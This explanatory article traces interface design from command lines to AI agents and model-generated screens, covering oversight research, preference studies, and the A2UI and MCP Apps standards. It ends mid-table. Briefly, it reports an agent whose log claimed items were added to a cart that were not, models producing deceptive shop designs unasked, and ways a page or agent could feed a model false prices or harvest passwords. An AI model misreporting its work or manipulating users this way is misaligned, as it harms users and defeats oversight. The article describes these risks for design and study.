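# Human–AI interfaces beyond the command line: generated screens, delegated tasks and human oversight

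## How people came to direct software by stating goals

An interface is the part of a program through which a person gives it work and sees the results. For most of the history of computing, people also had to work out the steps. To book a flight, they entered each step themselves, first by typing and later by clicking. Large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, let people state the result they want in ordinary words and leave the steps to software. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. People who give tasks to agents still need to provide oversight, which means noticing when an agent's actions or results need judgement and correcting them.

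### From typed commands to stated goals

The earliest computers allowed no back-and-forth. *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023) describes how users submitted a whole job, often as a deck of punched cards, and typically collected a printout the next morning. A slight error could ruin the run. Around 1964, time-sharing let people type one command and see the result before choosing the next. They no longer had to plan everything in advance, but they had to know the commands, and early systems gave them little feedback. Unix, for example, printed a message when a command failed but nothing when it succeeded.

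*Direct Manipulation* (1983), by Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, described the kind of interface that was replacing typed commands. In direct manipulation, a term Shneiderman had coined the year before, people work on visible objects through small, reversible actions whose effects appear at once. His favourite example was driving, in which the driver turns the wheel left, sees the view change and adjusts. Much office software of the time worked more like a car whose driver had to type LEFT 30 DEGREES to turn, then type another command to find out the car's position.

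Text editors showed the same contrast. A line editor displayed one line at a time, and the writer had to ask to see the effect of a change. A display editor showed a full page and redrew it at each keystroke. Shneiderman cites a finding by Roberts that people took half as long with display editors as with line editors. Much of his other evidence is weaker because it rests on the delight of people who already loved these systems. He also reports results that counted against using pictures. In one series of studies, people with a detailed flowchart understood and debugged programs no better than people with only the code.

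Nielsen counts typed commands and graphical screens as a single paradigm because in both the person gives the computer one command after another. He thinks the real change came with generative AI, where the person specifies an outcome. His example is a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet. Making that picture in Photoshop in 2021 would have taken hundreds of commands, but in 2023 an image generator produced four candidates in a few seconds. He was not happy with the space suits, though, and the tools available then gave poor support for revising a picture over several rounds. He added that people can find a result harder to correct when they don't know how the software produced it.

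### The gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) gave an earlier and more exact description of that difficulty. It sought to explain why some interfaces feel direct and others tedious, and identified two gulfs that take effort to cross. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goal and the actions the system accepts, and the person crosses it by turning the goal into those actions. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and the person's judgement of whether the goal has been met.

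Their example of the second gulf is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to read it several times and calculate the rate mentally. The gulf is wide even though the display provides all the necessary information, because it shows a level and the operator's goal is a rate. A dial that shows the rate directly removes most of the work, while adding more readings of the level would not.

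Practice can make software feel direct without narrowing the gulf between what a user wants to do and the commands the software accepts. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi, who thinks "delete that word" and finds that the fingers have already typed "dw". They reply that the feeling of directness is real, but that it comes from the user's own effort, and a newcomer still faces the whole gulf. An expert's comfort with a tool is therefore poor evidence of how well it is designed.

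Hutchins and colleagues also distinguished interfaces built as conversations from interfaces built as model worlds. In a conversation, the user describes a world that is not shown, and the system reports what happened in it. In a model world, the objects appear on the screen and the user manipulates them there. This feels more direct, but the researchers did not think it was always better. A script handles a repetitive job better than a hundred drags of the mouse, and pointing is a poor way to specify a whole class of things, such as every invoice older than a month. They also saw a trade-off in command languages: the closer one comes to the user's own way of thinking about one kind of task, the less it can express outside that task. Now that software can act on ordinary language, users can largely avoid this trade-off when giving instructions, but ordinary language does not by itself help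 them judge the results.

### One flight, four interfaces

Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* (2026) gives the example of a person who wants a non-stop flight to Chicago next weekend that costs under $300 and lands before 5 p.m.

The gulf of execution is widest with a command line. A traveller booking a flight has to know the search command, the airport code and the order in which to type them, and has to break the task into a search, a selection and a payment. If the program follows the Unix convention of printing nothing on success, the traveller needs another command to check whether the seat was booked.

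Travellers booking on an airline's website don't need to know any command syntax, but they still have to carry out every step themselves. Smashing Magazine lists ten steps, ending with a three-page checkout that includes offers of rental cars and travel insurance. Working through the steps keeps the gulf of evaluation narrow, because each click shows its effect and travellers see every fare before choosing one. The gulf widens when the site presents information in different terms from the traveller's goal. For example, if a site sorts flights by price but not by arrival time, a traveller who needs to arrive by a certain hour is in the same position as the operator with the water tank.

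A chat window takes the request as it stands. Saying it well is still work: Nielsen judged it likely, from literacy research, that half the population of rich countries cannot write well enough to get good results from a chatbot, though he offered this as an inference and not as a test of chatbots. If the system can only answer in text, the traveller then has to go to the airline's site and make the booking there, so most of the gulf of execution is still waiting. The answer also describes flights without showing them, and the traveller cannot tell from the prose whether a fare is current or invented. (Some systems now reply with a generated interface, an interactive screen that a model composes for the request.)

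An agent goes on to make the booking. The gulf of execution is narrowest in this case, although the traveller has to specify in advance choices that a website would have presented along the way, such as which Chicago airports are acceptable. The gulf of evaluation is wider than on the website, because the traveller did not see the flights that the agent passed over and may not know that it accepted the insurance. In a later essay, *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen concludes more generally that execution now takes little effort and evaluation has become the bottleneck.

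In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people at a large technology firm to have an agent put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read the agent's log, which listed all three items as added, and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### What an agent does between request and result

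An agent works in a loop. For the Chicago flight it might run as follows.

1. The person states the goal. The program around the model passes it on, along with a list of the tools that the model may use.
2. The model writes a plan, for instance to search for flights, discard those that break a condition, and book the cheapest of the rest. Some products let the person edit this plan before anything runs.
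3. The model makes a tool call, which is a structured request naming one tool and the values to give it, such as a flight search with a destination and a date. The model only produces the request. Ordinary software carries it out.
4. That software returns the result, perhaps a list of fares or an error message, and adds it to what the model reads next.
5. The model compares the result with the goal and chooses the next step: another call, a changed plan, a question to the person, or a final answer. Unless it stops there, the loop goes back to the third step.

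Coding agents follow the same pattern. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes them as taking a goal, planning changes, modifying files, running the code and its tests, and trying again. This loop lets an agent recover from many failures because it can act on error messages. It protects much less against a wrong assumption. If the model takes "next weekend" to mean the weekend after the one the traveller had in mind, every later search can succeed and the ticket will still be for the wrong day.

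Agents have two main approaches to using tools, which differ in what a person can see. An agent that calls tools directly sends a request to a service built for programs and gets back labelled data, with the price in one field and the arrival time in another. A computer-use agent operates websites and programs through their screens, by clicking, typing and scrolling. It typically receives an image of the page, chooses where to click or what text to enter, and then receives a new image. This lets it work on sites built only for people, but it needs many more small steps and depends on what is visible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked their agent to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, it never scrolled down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was on the screen. A direct request for the site's full list of recipes, had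 the site offered one, would not have failed in that way. However, a person can watch an agent use a browser, while a direct call shows nothing unless the designer builds a display for it. Systems often combine the two approaches. For example, Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research system in that study, can use a browser, run code and handle files.

The person sees the agent's work through a trace, the interface's record of the agent's plan, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. In Magentic-UI, the text runs down one side with a live view of the browser beside it, and an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot. The stated reasons need some caution because, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note from earlier research, a model's explanation of its behaviour may not match the process that produced that behaviour.

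### The 1997 debate between Shneiderman and Maes

People argued about whether to delegate to software long before software could do delegated work well. Shneiderman and Maes debated the question at two conferences in 1997 (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*). Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built what she called software agents, meaning programs that learn a user's habits, take initiative and keep running while the user does something else. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to sell a U2 album within two months, starting at $12, accepting no less than $9 and lowering the price only near the end.

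Maes's best argument for delegating to software was that people had too much to keep track of. She said direct manipulation dated from a time when a computer held only what its one user had put there. The web was vast and unstructured, it changed even when users weren't looking at it, and most of its new users had no training. She argued that more sliders and buttons would not help people keep track of it, and that people with too much to do delegate. She also thought a better interface would not remove the need to delegate, and said "I still wouldn't fix it" of her car's engine, even if the car had a perfect interface for the repair.

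Shneiderman argued that people can take responsibility for what a computer does only if they understand the display and can predict the effects of their actions. He also thought that people who delegate lose the chance to spot unexpected patterns, which they are very good at. For example, his group had plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. Odd yellow lines appeared, and the researchers suspected a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found drug arrests from a single county, all brought in on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such a pattern.

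The published version of the debate includes a note from Shneiderman about his autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. A colleague used it to photograph the debate, and nearly every picture came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, but also blamed the colleague who used it and perhaps the manufacturer, whose design didn't give adequate feedback.

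Shneiderman and Maes ended the debate closer than its title suggests. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" as long as the visible part stayed predictable. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Neither presented measurements comparing the two approaches, and Shneiderman ended by asking the field for studies of real users doing real tasks.

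They still disagreed largely because they had different kinds of work in mind. Shneiderman's examples were trained people working with orderly data. When a questioner raised cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had kept to applications where an error does little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Her argument from overload has grown stronger since 1997, but it was never meant to cover tasks where errors matter more, such as the purchases and production code that people now give agents. Maes also co-authored the paper by Dissanayake and colleagues, which defines effective oversight as recognising when closer evaluation is needed and re-engaging at the right moment. Delegation also comes in degrees, which researchers describe as levels of automation.

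### What automation leaves for people to do

Shneiderman answered the same questioner by pointing to research on control rooms and cockpits, where people had been supervising machines for decades. The classic paper in that field is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator gets the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

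Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like a novice, and will probably have to take over when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. Someone who steps in suddenly has also had no time to learn the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

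Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator has to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, although the plant installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than the operator does. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the automated systems that least often need a person may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

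Not all of this applies to a person using an agent. Bainbridge was writing about processes that keep moving while the operator thinks, and she remarked that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A traveller can look over an itinerary at leisure before paying, and a programmer can usually read a change before accepting it. The half-hour limit comes from tasks where almost nothing happens, so it may not apply to watching a busy trace. Her point about practice applies more readily, because people check work using knowledge they gained by doing it. One of the twelve regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that "my coding skills are getting rusty" from generating everything with AI. That is one person's impression, but it matches the decline Bainbridge described, and the person's code still needs checking.

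People can also stop checking while they still have the skill to do it. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less when it has usually been right. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

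## Deciding whether the answer should be text or an interactive screen

The form of an AI system's reply affects how easily a person can use and check it. Designers have four main options. Plain text contains only sentences. Formatted text adds headings, lists and tables, usually through Markdown, a set of typed symbols that a chat window turns into layout. A ready-made widget is an interactive component, such as a map or a date picker, that developers built in advance and the model fills with data. With a generated interface, the model composes the screen itself.

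### Matching the form to the request

The traveller looking for a flight to Chicago could need any of the four. "Does the cheapest one land before 5 p.m.?" takes a sentence to answer, while comparing six flights by price and arrival time is easier in a table. Choosing a seat calls for a seat map, which the airline's developers have already built and tested. A generated interface is worth considering when no existing component fits, such as when the traveller wants to see how the total cost changes with the dates, the airport and the number of bags.

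*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly matches content to components, with a sortable table for tabular data, a map for places and a zoomable chart for a series over time. It recommends that the model pick components from a curated library, because code written from scratch may be inaccessible or send form data to the wrong place. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) argues for generating more of the screen in data analysis. An analyst who asks about a jump in lost customers in May would get a chart with a region menu and a date selector, and could then refine the question by adjusting these controls directly.

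Text does well when the task is mainly to look something up. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries three tasks of increasing difficulty. Some used a chatbot and the others a dashboard showing the same data. On the easiest task, the chatbot group was more accurate (93% against 86%) and faster (81 seconds against 118). On the hardest, which required weighing many more pieces of information, the chatbot group was less accurate (47% against 50%) and slower, though neither difference was statistically reliable. The chatbot users reported less mental effort on all three tasks, but this advantage shrank as the tasks got harder. Designers had built the dashboard in advance, so the experiment compares text with graphics but doesn't test generated screens.

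People already working in a program may need guidance within it rather than a chat reply or a new screen. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested DOMSteer, a system that guides people by altering the page they are using. With DOMSteer, people finished their tasks in 182 seconds on average with 100% accuracy, compared with 242 seconds and 91.7% with a chat assistant. The experiment didn't test newly generated screens, so it doesn't show whether DOMSteer would do better than one.

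### Google's preference study

The best-known evidence for generated interfaces comes from a Google paper, *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026). *Generative UI* sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from AI models, and dropped 8 as potentially nonsensical or sensitive. It collected answers to each remaining prompt in five formats: plain text, formatted text, the top Google search result, a web page written in full by Google's Gemini model, and a website made for the prompt by a human expert. Two raters compared each pair of answers side by side, and each rater either chose one or said they were neutral.

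| Generated interface compared with | Preferred the generated interface | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| Top search result | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| Formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Expert-made website | 35.3% | 50.0% |

The remaining raters were neutral, and Leviathan and colleagues add these neutral ratings to the 35.3% when they describe the generated pages as at least comparable to the experts' in half of cases. The experts were freelance web developers who earned $100 to $130 per site, typically spent three to five hours on each, and could use AI tools. Pages by a professional design team that had studied its users would have been harder to match.

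The researchers also tested 100 hand-picked prompts, and raters preferred the generated interface to formatted text 90.5% of the time. However, many of these prompts, such as "flags with stars" and "freedom trail map", are requests for something visual.

Raters saw pages generated beforehand, so their ratings did not account for generation time. In real use, a page often takes a minute or two, or about half that if people start using it while the rest loads. The results therefore show which finished answer people prefer, but not which they would choose if one came immediately and the other came later. For "is 897 prime?", one of the hand-picked prompts, a person could read in a text answer that 897 is 3 × 299 long before an interactive page appeared. Ignoring the wait matters less for a two-week road trip plan, which someone may spend half an hour using, although each follow-up question could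 bring another wait.

Some evidence suggests that people tolerate the delay. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), reviewers handled bookings and similar service tasks on screens that a model generated while they waited. Each task had three reviewers, and in 85 of 100 tasks at least two of them found the wait acceptable. However, the reviewers were paid by the hour, and nobody asked them whether they would have preferred immediate text.

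The Google study also compared always generating a page with always writing text. An early version of the system's instructions required the model to build an interactive application even when someone asked for the time. A product that chose the form for each request could do better than either policy, but the study's averages are little help in deciding how it should choose.

### When people bring their own questions

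In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at which requests benefit from an interactive interface. They had the model Claude 3.7 write 100 queries, ten on each of ten subjects. Their system drafts an interface, scores it against criteria written for that query, and revises it up to five times. Three people compared each pair of answers overall and on seven qualities, such as clarity and efficiency, and the majority decided the result. In total, 428 people took part.

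The generated interface won on 84% of queries and Claude's text on 12%, with 4% tied. The "72% improvement in human preference" in the paper's abstract is the difference between those two figures, 72 percentage points. Against text from GPT-4o, the generated interface won 69% to 30%, a lead of 39 points. Claude's chat answers in the comparison were somewhat poorer than the real product's because the researchers removed the interactive element or separate document that 26% of them had included, leaving only text.

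In a second study, 76 people each supplied five queries of the kind they normally put to a chatbot, then compared both forms of answer. They preferred the generated interface for 50.8% of the 380 queries and chat for 41.1%, with the rest tied. That lead of about 10 points was smaller than in the first study, perhaps partly because the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both forms this time. Even so, this study is the better guide for designing a general assistant, because the judges knew what they had wanted from each question. Tastes also differed a lot, with 30.3% of participants choosing the generated interface for at least four-fifths of their queries and 18.4% choosing chat at least that often.

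In the first study, judges preferred generated interfaces in 93.8% of comparisons in data analysis but only 50.0% in advanced AI and machine learning. For the latter, Chen and colleagues suggest that continuous text suits mathematical explanation. Chat was also competitive on simple how-to questions. For a query about designing a high-school mathematics curriculum, one judge liked the chat answer because it laid out the steps clearly. Chen and colleagues' system builds an interface for every query, which they list as a limitation, and they suggest adding a classifier to decide when interaction is needed.

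### What people's preferences leave out

Neither research group scored whether the answers were correct, whether raters noticed mistakes, or whether people got better at a task with repeated use. Raters compared answers they had just seen for the first time, and appearance clearly influenced them. In the comparison with Claude's text, the widest gap among the seven qualities was in visual appeal, where raters preferred generated interfaces 89% to 3%.

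The advantage of interactive screens looks smaller when researchers measure results. *When Interfaces Speak* describes a benchmark of tasks such as changing a flight booking, in which an attempt succeeds only if it leaves the database exactly as it should be. Across nine models, a system that asked simulated users for details through generated screens had a success rate 4.5 percentage points higher than smolagents, a text-based agent program, when each had three tries. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the screens may not explain the whole improvement.

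The same researchers then had six people do tasks with identical content presented either as text or as a screen. The screen reduced the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. This helps someone who has to supply five details, but a whole form counted as one exchange however many fields the person filled in, so the count doesn't measure effort. The researchers also included only tasks whose screens had worked in every earlier trial.

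Structure can make an answer seem more trustworthy than its content justifies. Of the comments Chen and colleagues collected about credibility and professionalism, 86.5% favoured the generated interface, even though many people acknowledged that both versions answered the question reasonably well. These comments made up only 3.3% of the total, but other studies suggest a similar effect. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed novices making charts with ChatGPT. The charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each, yet participants trusted them because they looked clear, and rarely checked them. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool for reviewing research literature, 22 of 63 people expressed high trust in AI summaries they had not checked. The researchers suggest that fluent, well-structured output may make people feel less need to check, though they did not compare different designs.

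A polished screen could therefore hide a silent error, which is a mistake that triggers no warning or failed check, so a person must look for it. The evidence is indirect because none of these studies put the same mistake into a text answer and a generated screen and counted how many people caught it in each. However, participants in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), mostly computer science students, found chatbot answers easy to get but hard to inspect. A generated screen that shows the underlying records beside each conclusion might make errors easier to find than a paragraph would.

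### Changing layouts and accessibility

The expert in the earlier example could learn to type "dw" without thinking only because the command never changed, whereas a generated screen can change every time. In *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*, Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same prompts three times each and had experts score the results without knowing which model made them. One model's three versions of a simple chat screen scored 39%, 62% and 74% of the possible points. The models date from early 2025, and current ones probably produce fewer poor screens, but even good screens can put the same button in different places.

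*Calm Agent* (2026) argues that the drawbacks of regenerating a screen matter most for people who look in briefly on a task that continues without them. They may have to wait for the new screen and then find controls that have moved. Leviathan and colleagues can make their system use one set of colours and fonts, which helps pages look related but doesn't keep the controls in the same place.

Generated screens can help or harm people with disabilities. Sawicki and colleagues found that the models had difficulty meeting accessibility standards. When they asked one model to adapt a screen for students, it used smaller text and abbreviated labels, which made the screen harder to read. But a system can also generate the labels and structure that a website's developers left out. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that pauses when a request leaves a choice open, lists the missing details along with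 its default settings, and generates controls with headings that a screen reader can navigate.

*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) reports six studies of online marketplaces where people sell to each other. In the study that rebuilt pages with a model, all the participants preferred the rebuilt version, but only after they learned that a model had generated it. Some then asked how to go back to the original and how to tell what had changed. A product that rebuilds pages should display both answers on the screen.

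### Missing options and manipulative design

A generated form can also prevent people from giving the right answer. In one task in *When Interfaces Speak*, the user wanted to select two hotels but the screen allowed only one. In another, the cabin class was locked to "Economy" although the user needed "Premium Economy". The second fault is more serious because someone who overlooks the locked field can book the wrong seat. Of 1,200 sessions the researchers analysed, 416 ended without any valid use of the screen, although the simulated user may have been at fault in some. Someone typing a reply could have written "both hotels", so a generated form should include a free-text box.

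Some generated designs steer people towards choices that benefit the seller. *Deception at Scale* (2025) audited 15 types of online-shop component made by language models and found at least one deceptive design in more than half, although nobody had asked for one. Prompts that mentioned business interests, such as larger orders, increased the number significantly. Prompts that mentioned users' interests never reduced it by as much. The audit covered only shop components, and an assistant answering a question may behave differently. But the same problem could arise with any assistant whose maker earns money from what people buy, because the company controls the prompt that shapes the screen and users normally don't see it.

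Generated screens can be easy to understand but reveal little about how they work. *Beyond a Single Judge* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scored screens from 14 models using a panel of simulated raters whose overall scores closely matched human ones. On a five-point scale, every model scored above 4.5 for understanding but below 3 for transparency, which was each model's lowest score. The raters saw only screenshots, so the scores don't measure what happens when someone uses the screens. Simulated users with different levels of technical skill disagreed most about how much control a screen offered, which suggests that an average score can hide a design that suits only some people.

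### The argument over generating screens

Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) argue in Google's announcement of its system that people should no longer have to choose from an existing catalogue of applications. A page that explains gut microbes to a five-year-old needs different content and features from one for an adult, and no company can employ designers for every request. The preference results support using generated pages for explanations and exploration. They don't show that a page is always the better answer, since people preferred chat for two-fifths of their own queries, and the announcement acknowledges delays of a minute or more and occasional inaccuracies.

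In *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*, Nielsen argues that the 90% preference for generated interfaces over the top search result matters more than their loss to expert-built websites, because nobody can commission a website for each question. That is a fair point about one-off questions. He attributes the 90% to the effort people save by not having to navigate a general-purpose site. But formatted text requires no navigation either, and raters in the same study slightly preferred the top website to it, by 52.2% to 44.4%. Pictures and interactivity probably account for much of the appeal.

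Nielsen also predicted that AI would design better interfaces than people by late 2026, at least for simple problems such as a page on preparing a home for earthquakes. In Google's 2026 paper, the experts still did better than AI, but the paper tested a model from 2025, so it can't show whether the prediction is right.

A reader who commented on Nielsen's article objected that these systems break down when a task needs real structure, and that laboratory preferences rarely reflect the complexity of actual products. Nielsen had already excluded products like Excel from his claim. *When Interfaces Speak* also partly answers the objection, because its screens handled bookings that had to follow a database's rules. But its best system, a small model trained for the purpose, completed only 58% of tasks even with three tries at each, which is far too unreliable for an airline's checkout page.

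The objection about changing layouts is harder to answer for software that people use every day. A page used once has no layout worth learning, but an accountant who opens the same screen each morning has reason to learn where things are. Building generated screens from a library of fixed components makes them more predictable. For daily users, though, this answers the objection only if the components also stay in the same place, which makes the interface mostly fixed again.

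### A procedure for choosing

1. If a sentence or a short explanation settles the request, answer in text immediately.
2. If the person needs to compare several items without changing anything, use a table or a list.
3. If the person has to choose, enter or adjust something, look for a ready-made widget first, especially for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. If they are already working in a program, consider guiding them on the screen they have open.
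4. Generate an interface when no widget fits and the person is likely to use the result long enough to justify the wait. Show a short text answer while it loads.
5. Before releasing a system that generates screens, test samples with a keyboard and a screen reader, and look for missing choices, locked fields and preselected extras. Give people a free-text box, a view of the source data and a way back to the previous version.
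6. If people return to a generated screen, save its layout and change it only when they ask.

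## Building a screen that a model generates

A designer who decides on an interactive screen must then choose how much of it the model will write. The model can write an entire web page, list components for the app to draw, or call a tool that comes with its own screen. The more the model writes, the better the screen can fit a particular request, but the less developers can predict what will appear.

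### Letting the model write the whole page

Leviathan and colleagues gave the model the most freedom. For each request, their system has Gemini write a complete web page, which the browser runs unchanged. When someone asked for an in-depth explanation of fractals, the page included two related fractals side by side, and moving the mouse over one redrew the other. A developer would probably not have built that component in advance.

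The system adds three things to the model:

- **Tools.** A server lets the model search the web and generate images. It can return the results to the model, which improves the page, or send them straight to the browser, which is more efficient.
- **System instructions.** This is standing text that the model receives with every request. It sets out the goal, explains how to plan a page, gives examples, and lists technical rules such as how to call the tools and avoid common errors.
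- **Post-processors.** These small programs fix common faults that remain in the finished page. Others report errors or analyse the page.

To test how much the instructions mattered, the researchers had raters compare pages made with different versions of them and scored the results with Elo, the rating method from chess. The full instructions scored 57 points more than a minimal version that explained only how to find or make images and produce a valid page. Under the usual Elo formula, that means winning about 58% of comparisons. The choice of model made a much bigger difference, with Gemini 3 scoring 374 points more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which corresponds to winning about 90% of comparisons.

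Newer models also made fewer errors. On the prompts from LMArena, 60% of the outputs from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash had errors, while the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models had none. The older models' error rates depended heavily on the prompts, and were only 1% and 0% on the hand-picked set. According to the paper, faults in a page's code can still occasionally occur. A low rate of such faults is not evidence that the content is correct, since a page can run perfectly and show an invented fare.

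This freedom means waiting a minute or two and running code that nobody has reviewed. In *Developer's guide to Gemini Enterprise and A2UI integration*, Wang and Tian (2026) warn against letting agents send web code into another company's app. This could allow cross-site scripting, in which hostile code runs as if it were part of a site the user trusts. An agent outside the app's control could also insert misleading interface elements. Wang and Tian work for Google Cloud and are recommending an alternative, but the risks they name are well known in web security.

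### Drawing the screen from approved components

With A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface), an open standard that Google introduced, the model sends a description of the screen instead of code. The description is written in JSON, a text format for labelled data. A part of the app called the renderer reads it and draws the screen from a catalogue of components that the app's developers have approved. A2UI's basic catalogue has 18 components, including text fields, sliders and date pickers, but its maintainers expect developers to define their own catalogues for most finished products.

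Suppose the traveller finds no flight to Chicago under $300 and wants an email if one appears. Under A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), whose current text dates from June 2026, an airline's agent could send this message:

```json
{"version": "1.0",
 "createSurface": {
   "surfaceId": "fare_alert",
   "catalogId": "airline_components",
   "components": [
     {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
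      "children": ["email_field", "alert_button", "status_line"]},
     {"id": "email_field", "component": "TextField",
      "label": "Email", "value": {"@path": "/alert/email"}},
     {"id": "alert_button", "component": "Button",
      "child": "button_text",
      "action": {"event": {"name": "set_alert",
        "context": {"email": {"@path": "/alert/email"}}}}},
     {"id": "button_text", "component": "Text", "text": "Email me"},
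     {"id": "status_line", "component": "Text",
      "text": {"@path": "/alert/status"}}
   ],
   "dataModel": {"alert": {"email": "", "status": ""}}
 }}
```

1. **The message.** `createSurface` opens a new area of the screen and names the catalogue to use. Here it also carries the whole form, but an agent can send the components and data separately.
2. **The component list.** Each component has an identifier, and containers refer to their contents by identifier. The column called `root` holds the email field, the button and a status line. Because the list is flat, the renderer can start drawing once it has `root` and fill in the rest as it arrives.
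3. **The data binding.** `@path` links a component to a value in the data model, which is the form's store of information. When the traveller types in the email field, the renderer updates `/alert/email` on the traveller's device. It doesn't send anything to the agent yet.
4. **The click.** When the traveller presses the button, the renderer looks up the current address and sends the agent a message. The message gives the action's name, `set_alert`, the button and form it came from, the time, and the address.
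5. **The agent's update.** After setting the alert, the agent sends a new value for `/alert/status`, such as "We'll email you if a fare drops below $300". The renderer changes the status line and leaves the rest of the form alone.

Software can check the message against the catalogue before anyone sees the form. If the message names a component that isn't in the catalogue, or has a number where text belongs, the software can return the error for the model to correct. The form can also check what the traveller enters and, for example, disable the button until the email address is valid. The message names a checking function that the app already has, so the model doesn't need to send code for this either.

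A valid form can still fail to send the agent what a person enters. The specification's sample contact form has fields for a name, email address and phone number, but its button sends only the form's identifier, a time and whether the person wants a newsletter. The sample also omits an optional setting that would send all the form's data with each click. An agent using the form would therefore never receive the person's contact details, although the form looks complete. Developers can catch such mistakes by filling in a form and comparing what they typed with what the agent received.

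Wang and Tian write that A2UI stops a remote agent from injecting code or stealing login details through a component. The first claim follows from the design, as long as the renderer has no flaws, but the second is too strong. Without injecting any code, an agent could label an ordinary text field "Airline password" and receive whatever the person types.

A catalogue keeps buttons looking and working the same as elsewhere in the app, though their position may differ. It also moves some accessibility work from the model to the developers. A2UI requires renderers to pass labels to screen readers and to work out sensible defaults from the visible text. But the model can't build anything the catalogue doesn't allow for, so it couldn't make the linked fractals unless a developer had made a component for them.

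Developers can give up more freedom to gain speed. A2UI's *Roadmap* includes support for models that choose among predefined layouts instead of writing out a component list. It gives a speedup of up to 80 times for layout decisions, which account for only part of the time a person waits for an answer.

### Showing a screen that a tool supplies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. In January 2026, the MCP project adopted MCP Apps as an official extension that lets a tool display its own interactive screen in a chat. The tool's developer builds the screen in advance, and the model decides when to call the tool and what information to give it. The result is closer to a ready-made widget from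 another company than to a generated interface.

An airline could use MCP Apps to let the traveller choose a seat:

1. **The declared resource.** The airline runs a server that offers a seat-selection tool. The tool's description includes an address beginning with `ui://`, which points to a seat-map page on the same server. The chat app can inspect this page before showing it.
2. **The tool call.** The traveller asks for an aisle seat. The model calls the tool with the flight number, and the server returns the available seats.
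3. **The sandboxed frame.** The chat app displays the seat map in a frame within the conversation and passes it the list of seats. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code.
4. **The two-way messages.** The traveller clicks seat 14C. The page asks the chat app to call another of the airline's tools to hold it, which the app may first ask the traveller to approve. The page can also tell the model which seat the traveller chose.

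The sandbox stops the airline's code from reading the surrounding conversation or pressing the chat app's own buttons. To reach anything outside the frame, the code has to send the chat app a message, which the app can log or refuse. How well this works depends partly on the chat app's developers, because the standard lets them decide whether the app reviews pages and asks for approval.

A sandbox can't ensure that a page's content is accurate. The seat map may show an occupied seat as free or leave out a fee, and a fraudulent server could supply a convincing copy of an airline's payment page. The announcement tells users to vet servers thoroughly before connecting to them, but most travellers have no practical way to do that.

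The model can also receive false information from the page. According to the announcement, an app can "quietly update the model's context for later". A page could therefore show the traveller one price and give the model another, and the model would continue the conversation using the wrong price. A chat app could reduce this risk by displaying what each page has sent to the model.

### What each method gives up and where it is available

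| | Model writes the whole page | App draws from a catalogue | Tool supplies its own screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Almost anything a browser can run | Any permitted arrangement of approved components | Whatever the tool's developer has built |
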